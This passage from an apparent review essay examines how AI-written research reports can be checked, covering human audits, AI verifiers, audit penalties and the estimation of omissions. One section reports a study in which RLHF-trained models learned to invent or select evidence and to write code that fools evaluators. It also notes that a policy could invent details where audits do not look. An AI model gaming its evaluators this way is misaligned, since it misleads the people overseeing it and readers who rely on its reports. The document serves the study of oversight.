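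Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues also counted how verdicts on the hidden claims changed. Their shares match the accuracy after the first audit:

| Student alone | AI verifier | Student after audit | Share of hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |
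| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |

When the students were right and the verifier was wrong, the students kept their own verdict more than four times out of five. The verifier alone was right on about 73% of the claims, and the students and verifier together were more accurate than either alone.

The student and the verifier were both wrong on 11.2% of claims, and the audit corrected none of these because it rechecks only claims on which the two disagree. This is about the rate we would expect if their errors were unrelated (39% times 27%, or roughly 11%).

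It's less clear how much of the gain came from the verifiers' arguments. No group of students reviewed the reports again without them, and people may find more errors anyway when they reread a report. Planted errors may also be easier to argue about, because a changed number or a swapped author conflicts with a source the verifier can find. The three audit rounds took only 34.5% of the students' time, though, and the number of claims needing their attention fell from 621 to 361, 247 and then 182.

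### Do readers check at all?

Unlike raters, most readers aren't paid to check a report. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 US adults for the Pew Research Center in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. When a results page included an AI-written summary from Google, people clicked on a source cited in it in only about 1% of visits. People who commission a long report may well check more, since someone who wants a quick answer has little reason to check it.

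People also check few references when asked to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine chatbots but did not mention the references. Students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction stayed high even for systems with poor references. The study is small, and students may have already known some of the answers (one question was why leaves change colour in autumn).

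*Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoSLR, a system that drafts systematic reviews and makes the user approve each stage. After a session of about 15 minutes, 63 students, researchers and professionals rated how far they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking. Twenty-two (34.9%) chose 4 or 5 out of 5, 22 were neutral, and 19 chose 1 or 2.

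The participants described their trust, but nobody observed what they did with a report they needed. This kind of result therefore doesn't show that a third of users accept AI output unchecked, though people often read it that way. Some participants might check more or less carefully before publishing than their stated trust suggests. Islam and colleagues make the sounder point that a user can approve a checkpoint without reading anything. They suggest making important checkpoints more demanding, for example by requiring the user to open a cited source.

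Peer review doesn't reliably make up for this. In a survey described in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Thirteen of 75 authors admitted that they had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them.

Thumbs-up ratings from ordinary users contain little information about whether citations are correct, so a developer who wants to train an agent to cite accurately has to pay people or run software to check the citations.

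### Does training favour what looks sound?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the last step of the argument with people. The researchers trained a small model, Llama-2-7B, to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. The reward came from models that predicted human judgements. Evaluators then had 3 minutes to decide which of two answers was right, using the passage and the model's argument.

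Training the model led evaluators to approve 6 to 9 percentage points more of its answers, depending on the reward, but barely made the answers more correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward and from 47% to 70% with the other. With the first reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of answers after training, which is worse than chance. The model learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to make consistent arguments for false conclusions.

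The researchers found the same thing with programs. A pilot had shown that people typically test a program with two or three simple cases, so the researchers rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests. After training, the share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose by 18 percentage points. The trained model's programs had fewer of the faults people usually look for, but were harder to read.

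Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, and the rewards were ordinary approximations of human approval, so this is the best direct evidence for the argument. But the models were small by current standards, the passages had about 5,000 tokens, and the evaluators would surely have caught more if they had been given more than 3 minutes. The task also had no citations to web pages.

Current research agents get a different kind of feedback. DR Tulu's judge compared each cited claim with the snippet behind it, and the agent's citation precision rose sharply during training. An agent can't pass that check by inventing a figure and attaching a random snippet, unless the judge is careless. Training is therefore less likely to favour claims that only look sound when software can check them. That risk is more plausible for things that people and judges rarely check, such as whether the sources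 are reliable, whether they were chosen fairly and whether the conclusion follows from them.

### Random audits with heavy penalties

One reply is that nobody has to check everything. If a rater checks a few claims at random and punishes errors severely, false claims stop paying off. Suppose a false claim raises the rating by $g$ when nobody catches it. The auditor checks a share $q$ of the claims, recognises a false one with probability $d$, and subtracts a penalty $L$. On average, the false claim lowers the rating only if

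$$L > \frac{g}{q\,d}.$$

If an auditor checks 10 of a report's 113 claims and recognises 60% of the false ones it checks, the penalty needed to deter a false claim is about 19 times what the agent would gain by making it.

Heavy penalties also fall on true claims that the auditor wrongly rejects. If the auditor rejects a true claim with probability $f$, the claim loses $q f L$ on average. At the smallest penalty that deters false claims, this loss is $g f/d$. With $f$ at 0.2 and $d$ at 0.6, a true claim loses a third of the $g$ it adds to the rating. Auditing less often doesn't help, because the penalty then has to be higher. The agent would learn to avoid claims that are true but hard to verify.

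GRPO also limits the effect of a larger penalty because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If the audit catches one report in a group of eight and the penalty outweighs all other differences, that report's advantage is about −2.5, whether the penalty is 10 points or 1,000. A larger penalty only brings the other seven reports' advantages closer together. A developer could avoid this by applying the penalty after the division, though large penalties might then make training unstable.

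People couldn't audit every training report this way. Ten checks at 3 minutes each take half an hour, so auditing all 71,680 reports in DeepRubric's training would take about 36,000 hours. It makes more sense to have people audit a sample of the judge's verdicts and use what they find to correct the judge.

### Checking the most important claims first

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues sampled claims by importance and risk, rather than giving a founding date the same chance of selection as the report's main recommendation. They rated each claim from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (the conclusion fails without it), then drew 40% of the sample from level 5, 35% from level 4, 20% from level 3 and 5% from level 2. Within each level, claims that an AI checker had called unsupported were more likely to be drawn.

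Focusing checks on the highest-level claims can make a rater much more likely to check a single decisive error. If the error is one of 20 claims at that level and the rater uses all 10 checks there, the chance of checking it rises from 10% to 50%.

Weighting by risk directs people toward the claims that the AI checker flags, but it also makes them less likely to check the errors that the checker missed. Suppose a level has 20 claims, the checker flags 5, and flagged claims get three times the weight of the others. An error that the checker missed then has a 3.3% chance of being drawn first, compared with 5% in a plain random draw. A trainer can limit this problem by reserving part of the sample for random checks, which also give an unbiased estimate of the error rate.

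A policy could also adapt to the audits. If auditors check only important claims during training, the policy is not penalized for inventing details in the background sections. That may be acceptable for a reader who only needs the recommendation, but other people may quote those details later.

### Quotes beside the claims, and shorter reports

Checking is easier when the supporting passage appears next to the claim, as in GopherCite. The dossier reviewers took 19 seconds per finding, which shows that a good layout can make checking fast, at least for simple facts. At that speed, a rater could check 100 claims in about half an hour.

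Harder claims may not be much faster to check with quotes. In the later rounds of the Google DeepMind study, crowd workers who saw quotes and search results rated about 15 sentences an hour, close to the average of 14 in the round before. The quotes did make their ratings more accurate. But the agent still chooses the quotes, so selective quotation remains a problem.

Shorter reports take proportionally less work to check. A rater who checks 10 claims has a 33% chance of finding a single decisive error in a report with 30 claims, compared with 10% in a report with 100. Researchers might not mind shorter reports, since Hou and colleagues found that length had no significant effect on researchers' preferences, but ordinary users tend to choose longer answers. Most rubrics also reward coverage, so a developer who wants short reports would have to change the reward.

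A shorter report leaves more out. If the agent drops the local rebate from the report on heat pumps to save space, the reader has fewer claims to check but gets a worse answer. One compromise is a short report with a separate appendix, but the claims in the appendix still need checking, and even fewer people will read them.

### AI verifiers

Software can check every claim, so sampling is unnecessary, but the results depend on how good the software is. DeepFact-Eval, the verifier used in the second and third audits, looks for evidence beyond the cited page. It reads the whole report for context, runs several searches, summarises the documents it finds, and generates follow-up questions about details that the summaries omit. If the evidence isn't sufficient, it searches once more before giving a verdict.

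DeepFact-Eval running on GPT-4.1 judged 83.4% of the benchmark's claims correctly, compared with 69.1% for the best adapted research agent and 58.5% for the best traditional fact-checker. With GPT-5, its accuracy rose to 87.2%. These scores are probably a little too high, because the students had settled many of the benchmark's labels while reading DeepFact-Eval's arguments. The published figures imply that the GPT-4.1 version accepted more than a fifth of the unsupported claims.

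Checking a claim costs $1.16, or $0.21 if the verifier handles ten related claims together, though accuracy then falls to 76.3%. A report with 100 claims would therefore cost $116 or $21 to check. That's affordable for a report that informs a medical or financial decision, but too expensive for training. Checking 40 claims in each of DeepRubric's 71,680 reports would cost about $600,000 at the lower rate, while Zhu and colleagues put the cost of their entire project at $1,700.

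People can also focus on the cases where the AI is unsure. Jain and colleagues ran their verifier 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. The verifier was right on 87.7% of sentences, while crowd workers averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the verifier was least confident, a majority vote of the workers was more accurate (71.3% against 60.5%). Having people judge only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing them the verifier's search results and quotes raised it to 91.3%.

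The workers saw only 15% of the sentences, which saves a lot of time. But the verifier was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it handled alone. Those mistakes make up about three quarters of the errors that remain in the best version, and the method gives nobody a reason to check them.

People's accuracy also depends on what the software shows them. When workers saw the verifier's reasoning and verdict, they became more accurate on sentences it had judged correctly and less accurate on sentences it had judged wrongly. Seeing search results and quotes without a verdict helped them on the correctly judged sentences and did not measurably harm them on the others. Seeing two opposing arguments, a simple form of debate, neither helped nor harmed their accuracy.

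The DeepFact students, by contrast, saw full verdicts and reasons and were seldom misled. They were specialists and had committed to their own verdict before seeing the verifier's. Earlier research suggests that committing first makes people less likely to defer to a machine, and anyone designing a review process could add this step with little effort.

The benefit of assistance may not last, so a developer would have to keep measuring it. In a later round, the crowd workers had more practice and reached 82.7% on their own. Quotes and search results no longer helped them, and seeing the verifier's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them do worse.

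### Errors that the agent and the verifier share

Verifiers are most useful when they make different mistakes from the agent that wrote the report. In the first DeepFact audit, the students' mistakes looked unrelated to the verifier's. But this is only weak evidence that an agent's mistakes would be unrelated to a verifier's, because people had planted most of the errors in the text being checked. A planted error is a change to what the agent wrote, whereas a natural one may come from a misleading page that the verifier would misread in the same way.

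The verifier DeepFact-Eval missed at least one naturally occurring error that a human annotator caught. A report described a set of question-answering datasets as requiring several steps of reasoning, although one of them, Natural Questions, mostly requires only one step. DeepFact-Eval confirmed that the cited paper used all the datasets but overlooked the wrong description.

A verifier from another company may help, but it may still search the same web as the agent and find the same outdated rebate page. The agents in the DeepFact study came from OpenAI, Google and the Qwen family, and the verifier ran on models from all three. Comparing the share of natural errors the verifier missed for each company's agents would show whether it misses more when the agent is built on a related model. The published accuracy figures combine all the reports, so they can't be used for this comparison.

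Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues also had AI verifiers audit one another, which worked better than any of them alone. They plan to update the benchmark mainly in this way and bring the experts back once updates exceed 5% of the verdicts. This threshold is a sensible precaution against drift, but an error that all the verifiers share would never produce an update.

### Omissions

All of these methods start from claims in the report, so none of them can find a missing topic. If the heat pump report doesn't mention the local rebate, a random audit can't select it, and neither checking quotes nor shortening the report will reveal the omission. A verifier that searches widely can find evidence against a claim in the report, such as a large review that contradicts a cited trial, but it wouldn't normally look for a topic the report leaves out.

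To find omissions, someone has to repeat at least part of the research. Arvan and colleagues did this for researchers' online profiles by pooling the profiles their agent and human searchers had found and measuring what share of the pool each had found. They acknowledge that this measure cannot count profiles that every search missed.

A standard statistical method can estimate how much two searches both missed. Suppose one search finds 30 relevant sources, another finds 20, and 15 appear in both. The first search therefore found three quarters of the second search's sources. If the searches are independent, it probably found about three quarters of all the relevant sources too, so the estimated total is

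$$\frac{30 \times 20}{15} = 40.$$

Together they found 35 different sources, so about 5 are probably still missing. A grader could use this estimate to decide whether a report needs another search, without knowing what the answer should contain.

The estimate depends on the searches being independent. If both agents use the same search engine and similar queries, they might have 19 sources in common instead of 15. The estimated total would then be about 32, only one more than the 31 they found between them, even if the search engine had failed to return a dozen others to either agent.
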